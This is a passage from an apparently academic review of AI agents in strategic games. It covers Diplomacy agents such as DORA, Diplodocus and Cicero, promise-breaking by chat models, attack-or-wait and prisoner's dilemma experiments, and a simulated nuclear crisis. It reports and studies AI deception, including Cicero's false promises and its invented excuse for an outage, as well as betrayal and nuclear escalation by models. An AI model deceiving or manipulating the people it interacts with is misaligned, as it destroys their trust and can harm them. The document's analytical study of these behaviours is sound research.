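The two versions of DORA had the same rules and learning method but different random seeds. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that they reached different equilibria. For example, two allies attacking a third player must agree which unit attacks and which supports. Either arrangement works, but the attack fails if both units try to support or if the support order names the wrong move. An agent that has learned one arrangement will therefore do badly among agents that use the other. These conventions resemble the pair-specific ones of the pricing algorithms, except that all seven players share them.

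The scores suggest different equilibria but don't prove that either group had reached one, since DORA's method isn't guaranteed in general to find an equilibrium with seven players. Even very strong play can be far from equilibrium. In a two-player version of the game, DORA beat top human players with an average score of 78%, but an agent trained to exploit DORA beat it 90.5% of the time.

Bakhtin and colleagues got a different result with another agent, which started from networks based on human games and kept using human-like move suggestions during self-play. It averaged 36.3% against six SearchBots but only 3.2% against six DORAs. Further self-play lowered its score against the SearchBots to 28.4%, making it less suited to human-like opponents.

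Self-play can also produce behaviour that looks needlessly aggressive to people. In a later tournament, Bakhtin and colleagues entered DORA and three other agents in 200 games, each with one agent and six people. DORA's average score was 13%, and it ranked 32nd among the 43 participants who played at least five games. Three expert players reviewed its games without knowing which agent they were watching. One wrote that it "routinely picked fights in theaters it had no business being in". Another criticised it for attacking Italy when Italy was its only ally.

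These attacks may come from DORA's training against copies of itself rather than from a belligerent trait. One expert thought DORA failed to allow for human vindictiveness. If the copies rarely gave up an advantage to get revenge, DORA had little reason to learn that attacking several neighbours would turn them against it. The experts also saw plain blunders, so DORA's unfamiliarity with human conventions is probably not the whole explanation.

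Diplodocus, which Bakhtin and colleagues designed to fix this problem, also learns by self-play, but it maximises its expected score minus a penalty, which is λ times a measure of how far its policy differs from one that imitates people. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged scores of 27% and 26% in the tournament and ranked first and third.

The fourth agent, BRBot, comes closer to showing betrayal that nobody programmed. It was trained to find a best response to a fixed imitation of human players, and it averaged 23%. One expert noted that BRBot kept signalling to everyone that it wanted to cooperate but was still inclined to betray them when it had the chance. Another praised the more human-like version of Diplodocus for leaving weak allies alone when it could easily have taken their centres. These comments fit the idea that searching for a best response to trusting partners leads to betrayal,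 but they are the impressions of two people who watched different games. Experts also disagreed about that version of Diplodocus, with one rating its ability to cooperate as low and another calling it good.

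## Do language models betray in Diplomacy because of its rules?

Diplomacy's rules reward a well-timed attack on an ally, but studies of agents that negotiate in ordinary language don't show that the rules alone make the agents break promises. The best-documented of these agents is Cicero, which Meta entered anonymously in 40 online games against people in 2022. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that Cicero averaged 25.8% of the score, more than double its opponents' 12.4%.

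Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that the games had sum-of-squares scoring and a fixed end after the year 1908, two rules that can make a late attack on an ally worthwhile.

### How Cicero turned plans into messages

Cicero combined a planner that chose moves with a language model that wrote messages. The language model had learned from 40,408 human games containing about 12.9 million messages.

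The planner started from a prediction of what people would do, given the board and the conversation so far. It then assumed that each player balances its expected score against the same kind of penalty that Diplodocus used for departing from human play. Given these predictions for the other players, Cicero chose the move a with the highest

uᵢ(a) + λ ln τᵢ(a), with λ = 0.003.

Here uᵢ(a) is Cicero's expected score from move a, τᵢ(a) is the probability that the human-like policy would choose it, and λ is the weight on staying close to human play.

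A promise affects this choice through τᵢ, because people usually do what they have promised, but the effect is small. Suppose the human-like policy keeps a certain promise 95% of the time and attacks the other 5%. The penalty for attacking, relative to keeping the promise, is then 0.003 × ln(0.95/0.05), or about 0.009. If values are shares of the total score, Cicero would break the promise for any gain above 0.9 percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues used a larger λ to predict the other players, so Cicero predicted that they would follow the conversation more closely than it did itself.

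For each message, Cicero's planner gave the language model a list of moves for Cicero and the recipient. Cicero's moves for the current turn were the ones it planned to make at that moment. The recipient's moves were the ones that would be best for Cicero, out of those the recipient seemed likely to make. The researchers had trained the language model to write messages that matched such lists, and they describe the result as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

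Cicero could still send a sincere promise and break it by the end of the turn, because it replanned after every message it sent or received. Suppose it is playing France and expects 22% of the score from supporting England and 20% from attacking, so it promises support. Germany then offers to join an attack, which raises the value of attacking to 25%. Attacking is now better even with the 0.9-point handicap, so Cicero attacks.

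Cicero would probably not have warned England. Before sending a message, it estimated how the message would change the other players' moves, and it discarded messages that would make its own planned moves less valuable. A warning to the victim of an attack would usually make those moves less valuable.

Promises about later turns were even less connected to the planner's decisions, because the planner chose moves only for the current turn and a model that imitated people supplied the later ones. A promise to stay out of a province next year therefore reflected what a person might do.

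Cicero's language model also sometimes contradicted its plan by mistake. Experts judged 93% of its unfiltered messages consistent with the plan in a test of 126 situations. In a separate test, a filter caught 65% of contradictory messages and removed 24% of all messages. If both results held in real games, about 3% of the messages Cicero sent would have contradicted its plan, or roughly four per game.

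### Three readings of the transcripts

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, searched Cicero's game transcripts and called it "an expert liar". They reject a claim from Meta's team that it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. The two teams disagree partly over definitions. Meta's claim concerns what Cicero planned when it sent a message, whereas Park and colleagues count as deception any systematic production of false beliefs that serves a goal other than the truth.

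Each of these cases has three possible explanations. Cicero may have made a promise it already planned to break (a planned lie), it may have changed its plan after making the promise, or its language model may have written a message that the plan didn't support (a faulty message).

In the most serious case, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and then told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain this, because Cicero had planned the attack before it made the promise. The order of the messages does favour a planned lie. A change of mind is still possible, but Cicero would have had to switch to defending England and then back again. The promise could also have been a faulty message, which would require only one error. Cicero's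 plans were lists of moves and couldn't include conditions such as "if anyone invades", so its language model may have written what a person would say in that position.

In another case, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone and soon after proposed to Germany that they attack England. A change of plan would explain this well, but if the agreement was meant to last, it also covered later turns, so the planner may never have supported it.

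As Austria, Cicero broke a non-aggression agreement by attacking Russia. When Russia's player asked why, Cicero said it had expected Russia to take some easy gains in Turkey and then attack. This answer describes fear in the game-theoretic sense, but it is poor evidence of why Cicero attacked. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the plans gave them little control over how Cicero explained its actions, so the language model may have produced the kind of excuse people give. Cicero could have already planned to attack when it made the agreement, or it could have changed its plan afterwards.

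In the last case, Cicero said something false that had nothing to do with moves. After a ten-minute outage, a player asked Cicero where it had been, and it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. This may have made Cicero seem more human, but no plan for the board could have produced it. The reply most likely came from imitating human chat.

Cicero's plan at the moment it sent each message would show which promises were sincere. If a promise was already false then, the filters would still make it hard to tell a planned lie from a faulty message. A false reassurance that passed the filter for contradictions would probably also pass the filter for value, while a message that revealed the attack would not. The errors that got through would therefore tend to help Cicero, even without a planned lie.

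*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classifies Cicero as deceptive because of what it led other players to accept, regardless of what its designers intended. The paper attributes the deception to Diplomacy, a game that penalises players for disclosing hostile plans. But that penalty gives players a reason to keep quiet about an attack, which they can do without making false promises.

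### How often Cicero broke its word

Park and colleagues looked for examples of deception, so their cases don't show how common it was. To measure this, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games for *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, each with two to four people and Cicero in the remaining seats. The people knew a bot was playing. They entered their intended moves before negotiating and marked whether each message they sent was a lie.

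A program then translated the messages into moves. It counted a broken commitment when a player said it would make a move and didn't. It counted persuasion when a player made a move that someone had suggested and that wasn't in its original plan.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| **Cicero to people** | 0.76% | 10.9% |
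| **People to Cicero** | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| **People to people** | 1.5% | 21.1% |

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, and Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that it was less deceptive and less persuasive than people. The conclusion about deception depends on counting per message, because Cicero sent about twice as many messages per seat as people did. Per seat, it broke nearly as many commitments in a game as people did, about 1.3 compared with 1.4.

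The program was also unreliable. When experts checked it, only about half of the broken commitments it reported were real, and it missed 29% of the real ones. It could detect only promises of specific moves, so it would have missed a broken alliance or non-aggression pact. Park and colleagues accuse Cicero of breaking such promises, among others, so the low rates don't refute their accusation. The researchers recorded Cicero's plans, but they used the plans to measure persuasion and compared its promises only with its final moves.

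*Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (Lee, 2024) quotes one of the researchers, Jonathan May, as saying that Cicero repeats what Diplomacy players have said before and that its talk is "not reflective of what it's actually doing". His remark supports the faulty-message reading, but it is an impression and fits poorly with the 93% consistency Meta found in its own test.

People lied more often to Cicero than to each other, marking about 5.3% of their messages to Cicero as lies (273 messages) and 2.0% of their messages to other people (45 messages). The researchers suggest that players thought Cicero didn't hold grudges. If so, the difference fits a payoff explanation, because a liar loses less when the victim won't retaliate. But people also suspected lies from Cicero twice as often as from each other, so some may have lied because they expected Cicero to lie too.

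### Does winning require deceit?

Wongkamjan and colleagues also tested how much Cicero's messages helped it, using 180 games between copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. Depending on the game, the three sent ordinary English, only the parts of messages that concerned moves, or random messages from old games. Copies did best when they sent messages about moves, but they gained only 0.2 more supply centres than with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

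Copies of Cicero may pay less attention to messages than people do, so this test doesn't show that Cicero could have beaten people without sending messages. But the test and the low rate of broken commitments together count against the view that Diplomacy requires deceit. Cicero seems to have won mainly through better tactics. A weaker player might need deceit to win, and even a strong player might win more often by deceiving. For example, the contract-breaking agents described earlier won more often than agents that always kept their contracts.

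If payoffs drive deceit, lies should be more common where the liar has something to gain. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, built a lie detector around this idea, using Cicero's estimates of how good a position is. Suppose player j makes an offer to player i. Let âᵢ and âⱼ be the moves in the offer, aᵢ what player i would otherwise do, and aⱼ what player j might do instead of keeping its word. The researchers calculate three quantities:

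- Bait, uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, âⱼ): what the recipient gains by accepting an honest offer.
- Switch, uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(âᵢ, aⱼ): what the recipient loses if it accepts and the sender breaks its word.
- Edge, uⱼ(âᵢ, aⱼ) − uⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ): what a sender that breaks its word gains from having its offer accepted.

Suppose Austria makes Italy an offer. Italy can expect 14% of the score if it sticks to its own plan, 18% if it accepts and Austria is honest, and 9% if it accepts and Austria attacks. Austria can expect 20% from attacking if Italy has accepted and 15% if it hasn't. Bait is then 4 points (18 − 14), Switch is 9 (18 − 9) and Edge is 5 (20 − 15). The offer is attractive but risky for Italy, and a dishonest Austria profits if Italy accepts.

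The detector combined these quantities with the wording of each message. The test set was 1,000 messages from human games, 80 of which the senders had marked as lies. The detector flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. A Llama 3.1 language model caught more than half of the lies, but it flagged 45.5% of all messages.

The detector's precision is only weak evidence that payoffs lead players to lie, because the detector also used the messages' wording and missed three-quarters of the lies. In its one false alarm, Germany could have made a short-term gain by betraying Russia but kept its word. The messages came from 12 human games, in which players marked only about 5% of what they wrote as lies.

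### Models without special training

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets ordinary chat models play the full game. It describes the board in text, lists the legal moves and lets the models negotiate before each turn. The researchers report that the models made promises, schemed and betrayed each other without specialised training. But the models had probably been trained on a good deal of text about Diplomacy and betrayal, so these tactics didn't necessarily come from the game's rules.

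The researchers tracked the promises of four 2025 models, each playing France in eight games. One instance of GPT-4o picked out the promises, and another compared them with the orders that followed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the fewest, 35.2% on average, and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 broke the most, 51.2%. (These are shares of promises, so they can't be compared with the shares of all messages in the Cicero study.) The rates varied widely with the type of promise:

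| Promises broken | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| **Qwen3** | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| **Mistral-Small** | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| **Kimi-K2** | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models have some understanding of what a promise would make them give up strategically, since they break the promises that would most limit their freedom. But a lack of skill could produce much the same pattern. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but to keep a promise of support it must name the right units and provinces. The models' orders were invalid 6% to 14% of the time, and the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so some apparent betrayals may have been botched orders.

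Promises of defence, which include non-aggression pacts, are probably a better measure of betrayal. Kimi-K2 broke about half of these promises and Gemini less than a fifth. Differences in what the models promised explain little of the overall gap between them. If Kimi-K2 had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48% of them.

All four models had the same rules and starting position, so the rules can't by themselves explain why Kimi-K2 broke more promises. A trait of the model may explain it, but Kimi-K2's messages were aggressive towards weak opponents and restrained towards stronger ones, so its behaviour depended on whom it faced. It was also one of the most successful players, and a growing power has more neighbours to betray. With only eight games per model, the exact rates are uncertain. The GPT-4o judges agreed with each other on 84% of a sample of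 messages, but they could have made the same errors.

The wording of the prompt strongly affected how aggressively models moved. With the basic prompt, Mistral-Small ordered its units to stay put 58.9% of the time. Duffy and colleagues wrote three increasingly aggressive prompts, and the figure fell to 24.1% with the last, which told the model that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards". A similar model, Devstral-Small, won three of ten games with the basic prompt and nine of ten with the most aggressive one. The rules were the same in both cases, so its caution under the basic prompt was far from a best response. The researchers did not report whether the aggressive prompts also led to more broken promises.

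Agreements may hold some models back. OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points on the researchers' scale when the models couldn't negotiate, but by only 0.65 when they could. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies. If so, it gave up points that a best response would have taken. But the 0.65-point gap was well within chance variation, and the comparison doesn't show that negotiation caused the change.

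### Changing the rules

Researchers still need to test the same models under different rules. In the earlier three-player example, attacking an ally was worth more than keeping the alliance when the game used sum-of-squares scoring, but worth less when survivors shared a draw equally. A model that responds to payoffs should therefore keep more of its promises under the second rule. If Kimi-K2 broke more promises than Gemini under both rules, even when this lowered its score, it would be more plausible that a trait of the model explains its betrayals.

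Binding agreements would test whether models attack because they expect betrayal. Suppose the software carried out whatever moves two players had agreed on. Models that had attacked for this reason should then sign agreements readily and leave the borders those agreements cover undefended. Models that had attacked to gain territory should avoid such agreements, or sign them with some neighbours and attack the others.

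Researchers would also have to separate a model's intentions from its skill and its expectations about its partner. They could let the model choose between two ready-made sets of orders, one that keeps its promise and one that breaks it, so that a botched order couldn't be mistaken for betrayal. To test the effect of expectations, they could vary whether the partner had kept its word so far.

Duffy and colleagues already have a suitable method, which replays one turn of a game 30 to 120 times using about one-eightieth of the usual computation. A researcher could freeze a game just after a promise and change only the scoring rule before the model chooses its orders. Replaying a single turn would leave out any later retaliation, so the researcher would need full games to find out whether breaking the promise benefited the model.

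## Do language models attack because of the payoffs?

Language models respond to the payoffs described in a prompt, but those payoffs don't fully explain when the models attack. Different models given the same payoffs behave very differently, and a single model may change its behaviour when only the wording changes. This is easier to see in simple games than in Diplomacy, where a model also needs skill with units and provinces to carry out its choice.

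Chupilkin's attack-or-wait game, described earlier, ends with the first attack. Copies of each model played it in four versions:

- Baseline: two agents, an unknown number of rounds and no messages.
- Three players: the same, with a third agent.
- Known end: two agents, both told that there would be exactly ten rounds.
- Messages: the baseline plus a public message log.

The software stopped every game after ten rounds, whatever it had told the agents. Each model played each version 20 times, which makes 320 games. Chupilkin counts a game as a war if anyone attacks. The averages and differences he reports imply these war rates:

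| | Baseline | Three players | Known end | Messages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 96.3% |
| **Gemini** | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 85.0% |
| **GPT-5 Mini** | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% | 75.0% |
| **Sonnet** | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 32.5% |
| **All models** | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% | 72.2% |

How important the situation looks compared with the model depends on which versions he ran. With all of them included, the averages differ by about 58 points between versions and 64 points between models. Without the known-end version, the gap between versions would be 39 points and the gap between models 85.

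The individual cells show that telling the agents when the game would end affected the two models differently. In the baseline, GPT-5 fought 95% of the time and Sonnet never fought. Once the agents knew when the game would end, both models always fought. A fixed amount of aggression in each model, added to the effect of the situation, would not produce this pattern.

### Choices made in the first round

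Of the 52 baseline wars, 51 began in the first round. The agents that started them weren't retaliating and had learned nothing about their partners, so the war rates mostly measure how a model opens the game after reading the prompt.

War rates also overstate how often agents attack, because one attacker is enough for a war. GPT-5 Mini's games ended in war 75% of the time, which is the rate we would expect if each copy attacked independently with probability 1/2. The same calculation gives attack rates of about 78% for GPT-5 and 68% for Gemini. These rates predict about 26 baseline wars with two attackers and 26 with one, and the actual numbers were 27 and 25. So even GPT-5 probably didn't attack in about one opening move in five, and whether a particular game was peaceful depended partly on chance.

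The three-player result needs a similar correction. Even if every copy had kept its baseline attack rate, adding a third player would have raised the average war rate from 65% to about 71%, because more agents could attack. The observed rate was 81.3%, so this effect accounts for over a third of the rise. Chupilkin suggests that agents felt more vulnerable with two possible attackers, which may explain the rest, including Sonnet's wars.

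The effect of messages is harder to interpret. Agents could read each other's messages only from the second round, yet 33 of the 34 wars in this version began in the first round, compared with 51 in the baseline. Most of the reduction therefore came before anyone had read a message. The mention of a message log may have led agents to expect cooperation or to think the task called for it. The messages were not binding, so the payoffs were the same with or without them.

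### One equilibrium or several?

The table suggests an explanation. Peace and attack might both be equilibria when the end is unknown, and the models might select different ones. With a known end, only attack would be left, so the models would converge on it. Whether this is right depends on whether payoffs add up from round to round, which the prompt doesn't specify. It only ranks the outcomes of a round.

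If only the final outcome counts, an agent should attack in the first round of every version. If its partner waits, the agent gets the best outcome and loses nothing by ending the game. If its partner attacks, it avoids the worst outcome. The only equilibrium is for both to attack immediately, so telling the agents when the game will end should make no difference.

Now suppose payoffs add up until the game ends, and R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 2. Nobody can retaliate for an attack, but the attacker gives up all the peaceful rounds that might have followed. If γ is the chance of another round, lasting peace is worth 3/(1 − γ), which is at least as much as the 4 from attacking when γ is 1/4 or more. It is also an equilibrium for both players to attack immediately, because waiting while the partner attacks earns 0 instead of 2.

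With these payoffs, agents can stay at peace until the last round even if they know when the game ends. In round ten, both agents attack and get 2. In round nine, an agent that attacks a waiting partner gets 4 and ends the game. If it waits, it gets 3 in that round and 2 in the last, for a total of 5. It would lose even more by attacking earlier, so nine rounds of peace followed by an attack from both agents is an equilibrium. The unravelling argument from the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma works here only if T is greater than R + P.

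All three cases below fit the ranking in the prompt, and immediate attack is an equilibrium in each of them.

| How payoffs count | Can peace last with an unknown end? | Can peace last with ten known rounds? |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the final outcome counts** | No | No |
| **Payoffs add up, with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4, P = 2** | Yes, if γ is at least 1/4 | Yes, until round ten |
| **Payoffs add up, with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5, P = 1** | Yes, if γ is at least 2/5 | No |

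Only the third case supports the neat explanation, and nothing in the prompt favours that case over the others. The models may have interpreted the game that way, or they may have fought in every game with a known end because they recognised a textbook problem and gave the textbook answer.

The same ambiguity affects which models were playing a best response. If only the final outcome counts, GPT-5's baseline attacks were best responses and Sonnet could have done better by attacking. If payoffs add up as in the second case, the reverse is probably true. Baseline games that stayed peaceful in the first round nearly always stayed peaceful for all ten, which is worth 30 points. A copy of GPT-5 that waited would have had about a 22% chance of this, for an average of about 6.7 points, while attacking would have earned it about 2.4. Attacking could still be the best response if being attacked were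 far worse than 0, which the ranking also allows. A prompt with numerical payoffs and a rule for adding them up would remove most of this uncertainty.

### Multiplying the payoffs

Researchers can check whether a model acts only on the payoffs in its prompt by multiplying every payoff by ten. This leaves each best response and each equilibrium the same, so the model's behaviour should stay the same too.

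Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) tried this with three models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*. GPT-4o defected more as the payoff numbers got smaller, while Mistral Large did the opposite. The paper's results on language effects are less reliable because its main text lists Vietnamese among the languages that produced the most constant defection, but its appendix reports that Vietnamese produced the most unconditional cooperation.

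A larger follow-up by Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, used five models, five languages and ten scales, from 0.01 to 1,000. It covered 10,000 games, in each of which a model played ten rounds against a copy of itself. The prompt described a criminal interrogation and gave these penalties, which each agent had to keep as low as possible:

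| Own penalty | Other chooses A | Other chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose A (defect)** | 6 | 0 |
| **Choose B (cooperate)** | 10 | 2 |

The agents knew how many rounds there would be, so constant defection was the only equilibrium outcome at every scale. Cooperation still changed substantially with the scale, often in opposite directions for different models, and the size of the effect depended on the language.

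A model with a stable preference can still show a scale effect, because the preference may not grow with the payoffs. Suppose a model gains 1 point by attacking, but its aversion to betraying its partner is equivalent to losing 2 points, so it doesn't attack. If the researchers multiply the payoffs by ten, attacking gains 10 points while the aversion is still equivalent to losing 2, so the model attacks. As Han and colleagues point out, the prediction that scaling won't change behavior applies only to an agent that cares about nothing except the stated penalties.

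Another of their results looks more like confusion than preference. They told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish. When no penalty was greater than 1, all five models chose B more often if told they were selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini chose B more often if told they were cooperative.

The models may have mistaken small penalties for rewards. If the numbers in the table are rewards, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but with the roles of the two options swapped. Choosing B always earns more (10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0), and mutual A is the cooperative outcome. A selfish agent that made this mistake would choose B, and the researchers would record it as cooperating. Huynh and colleagues suspected a similar mistake when Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to maximise its penalties at the smallest scale in Vietnamese. The Arabic and Chinese prompts in the follow-up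 could have encouraged this mistake, because they listed penalties but told the agent to maximise its reward. Differences between languages may therefore result from faulty instructions as well as from any associations a model has with a language.

Han and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't treat cooperation rates as fixed traits of a model. A rate measured at one scale may not hold at another. Models still differ a great deal, and most of the variation in the data came from which model was playing and how that model reacted to the scale.

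Models can also respond sensibly to payoffs without playing an equilibrium. Huynh and colleagues had three agents choose whether to put 10 points into a shared pool, which the software multiplied and divided equally among them. With multipliers of 1.1, 2 and 2.9, a contributor got back about 3.7, 6.7 or 9.7 of its own 10 points. Keeping the points was the better choice in every case, and the agents knew there were ten rounds, so the only equilibrium was for nobody to contribute. But contributions rose with the multiplier. Agents would behave this way if they gave some weight to the others' gains, or if they made mistakes more often when those mistakes lost them fewer points.

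### Changing the story

A few experiments vary the story around a game separately from its payoffs. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) gave 14 models realistic scenarios with the structure of games such as the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, first without payoffs and then with them. Adding the payoffs raised the share of equilibrium choices by 7.7 percentage points and lowered the share of choices that were best for everyone by 10.6 points. When given only the payoffs of 490 prisoner's dilemmas, with no story, the vast majority of the models chose the equilibrium.

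A payoff table shows the model what is at stake, but it also signals that the task is a game theory exercise. A model might defect because of the payoffs or because it has learned that defecting is the expected answer to such exercises. This experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and the same doubt applies to Chupilkin's ranked outcomes.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reworded a shared-pool game as a community project without changing its mechanics. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B gave about 18.7 of its 20 tokens under the original wording and 18.8 under the new. With OpenAI's o1-mini, the share of free riders fell from 69.3% to 45.7%, but o1-mini remained much less cooperative than Llama. The difference between the two models therefore didn't come from the technical wording, or from the payoffs alone, which were the same for both.

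Models sometimes cooperate where the only equilibrium is competitive. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had copies of Google's Gemini Pro choose how much to produce in a market where more output lowers the price for everyone. In one version with two firms, each firm produces 5 units and earns 25 in the one-round equilibrium. If each produced 3.75, each would earn about 28.1, but either could then raise its own profit to about 31.6 by producing more.

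Two agents started with an output of 5 and reached 3.75 by the fifth round. When the researchers made one of them overproduce, the other raised its output, then returned to 3.75 after the first cut back. Cooperation broke down near the end of a ten-round game, and in the last round an agent played its exact best response. The agents therefore took future rounds into account, although payoffs alone would not have led them to cooperate in a game with a known end.

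The prompts also explain part of this behaviour. When Yao and colleagues told agents to maximise only the current round's profit, the agents moved to the equilibrium, as they should have, because that instruction changes the payoff they are pursuing. In a second game, where agents bid for shares of a resource, the prompt set low-bid cooperation as the goal and included instructions to match low bids and punish high ones. The agents cooperated, but this is better evidence that they follow instructions than that they prefer cooperation.

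### Profiles and playing styles

*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, which found dimensions of competitiveness and trust, provides evidence that models have traits that carry across games. It compared ten open-weight models from four families. Each pair of models played each game 300 times, so all the models had the same rules and nearly the same opponents. Each play was a single round, so no model could retaliate or learn about its partner. The study did not vary the payoffs within a game.

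The first dimension, competitiveness, captured 43% of the differences between models, and trust captured 26%. These figures are less impressive than they sound because they summarise only seven scores from four of the five games, and some scores overlap. For example, one stag hunt score is how often a model chose to hunt the stag, and another is how often both players did. Two dimensions would capture at least two-sevenths of the variation (29%) even if the scores were unrelated, and with only ten models, chance correlations would push this well above 29%. The trust dimension is also hard to interpret as a single tendency, because models that ranked high on it tended to hunt the stag but compete harder as producers in a market.

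The results in Chicken are clearer evidence of a habit. IBM's Granite4.1 8B drove on in 96% of rounds, while the smaller and larger Granite models always swerved. The 8B model scored 69.6 out of 100 and the other two scored about 87 against nearly the same opponents, so its policy was far from a best response. But the same model earned the lowest profit of all ten in the market game, where most Granite models restricted their output, so its aggression in Chicken may have been a reaction to one prompt.

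Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, looked for consistent styles within one game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They ran seven tournaments in which small models from OpenAI, Google and, in the last tournament, Anthropic played against each other and against programs such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. After each of five phases, the highest-scoring strategies gained copies and the lowest-scoring ones lost them. Every model received the same prompt, which stated the payoffs (R = 3, S = 0, T = 5, P = 1) and the chance that the match would end after each round.

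This prompt is much more specific than Chupilkin's, because it gives numbers and tells the model to maximise its total score. Threats of retaliation can support steady peace only when the chance of another round is at least 50%, so they can do so when the chance of ending is 10% or 25%, but not when it is 75%. If models differed only in which equilibrium they selected, they should all have stopped keeping the peace at 75%.

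Payne and Alloui-Cros found that Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and adapted to changing conditions, while OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative even in hostile environments, with catastrophic results. Anthropic's Claude was the most forgiving and often cooperated again after an opponent had exploited it. OpenAI's models gave up points they could have won by defecting, so the payoffs don't explain why they kept cooperating. A tendency to cooperate explains it better, although a failure to work out the best response would produce much the same behavior.

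The models received identical prompts, so wording doesn't explain these differences, which also appeared under different odds of another round and so aren't limited to one set of incentives. But the researchers ran each of the four main combinations of model generation and chance of the game ending only once, and the mix of opponents changed as strategies spread or died out. The company styles also come from one game and models that are now old. In Chupilkin's baseline, OpenAI's GPT-5 was the model most likely to end up at war, so a company's models don't necessarily keep the same style across generations or games.

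### Reasons the models give

When the game had a known end, Gemini explained its attack by working backwards from round ten, and GPT-5 gave a shorter version of the same argument. These explanations are weak evidence of why the models attacked. Chupilkin's prompt asked for an action, a message and the reasoning, in that order. A language model produces text from beginning to end, so a model that followed this order chose its action before it wrote its explanation. Some models reason privately before they answer, but the logged explanation would then be a later summary of that reasoning.

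Comparing each model's behaviour with and without a known end gives better evidence than its written explanations. GPT-5 fought almost as often without a known end, so it hardly needed an argument about the last round to attack. The known end clearly affected Sonnet.

The textbook argument may also be wrong for this game, since some payoffs that fit the prompt allow nine rounds of peace. A model's output might include the argument because the model used it to decide, or because text about games with a known end usually includes it.

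Counting the explanations doesn't solve the problem. Chupilkin sorted them by recurring phrases and found that only 27.3% of those in the known-end version used backward induction, although every game ended in war. Long games also produce more explanations than short ones. In the baseline, Sonnet's 20 peaceful games produced 400 of the roughly 666 explanations. The most common reason in the baseline, the hope of cooperating for an unknown number of rounds, therefore comes largely from Sonnet, the only model that never attacked.

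Payne and Alloui-Cros asked the models to explain their reasoning before choosing a move, so the reasoning could have affected the choice. They collected almost 32,000 explanations and argue that the reasoning was integral to the decisions, because the models couldn't have relied on memorised answers in such unfamiliar tournaments. But even without memorisation, a general tendency to cooperate or defect could have produced both the move and a matching explanation. A researcher could test this by editing the explanation before the model chooses, for instance by changing a 25% chance of the match ending to 75%, and seeing whether the move changes.

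## What do the simulated nuclear crises show?

In the best-known simulation of this kind, language models used nuclear weapons in nearly every game, but the rules favoured whichever side escalated further. The high rate of nuclear use is therefore weak evidence that the models are disposed to aggression. One model held back despite these rules and lost, and its restraint is better evidence of a tendency in the models.

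In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast their opponent's move. They then simultaneously chose a public signal of their intentions and an action, which did not have to match the signal.

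The actions came from a ladder of 30 options. The models saw only descriptions, but the software gave each option a number:

| Value | Option |
|---|---|
| **−95 to −5** | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| **0** | All forces return to their positions before the crisis |
| **80** | Full-scale conventional assault |
| **125** | Announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
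| **450** | Tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| **725** | Several tactical strikes, with a threat of worse |
| **850** | Threat to destroy major cities |
| **950** | Final warning before a strategic strike |
| **1000** | Full nuclear war |

At least one side reached 450 in 95% of games, or 20 of the 21. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went above 125. Nuclear strikes were still a small part of play. Payne counts 28 actions of 450 or more that had a following turn, and final turns could add at most 42, so these actions made up no more than about 11% of the roughly 650 in the tournament. (The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to a different result, since both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games too.)

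No model ever chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action anyone took was 0, which the models chose 45 times.

### What the rules reward

A side wins immediately if its lead in territory reaches 5 points. Otherwise the side that is ahead when time runs out wins. After each turn, the side with the higher action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. The table shows that gap from A's point of view:

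| | B returns to start (0) | B assaults (80) | B uses a tactical weapon (450) |
|---|---|---|---|
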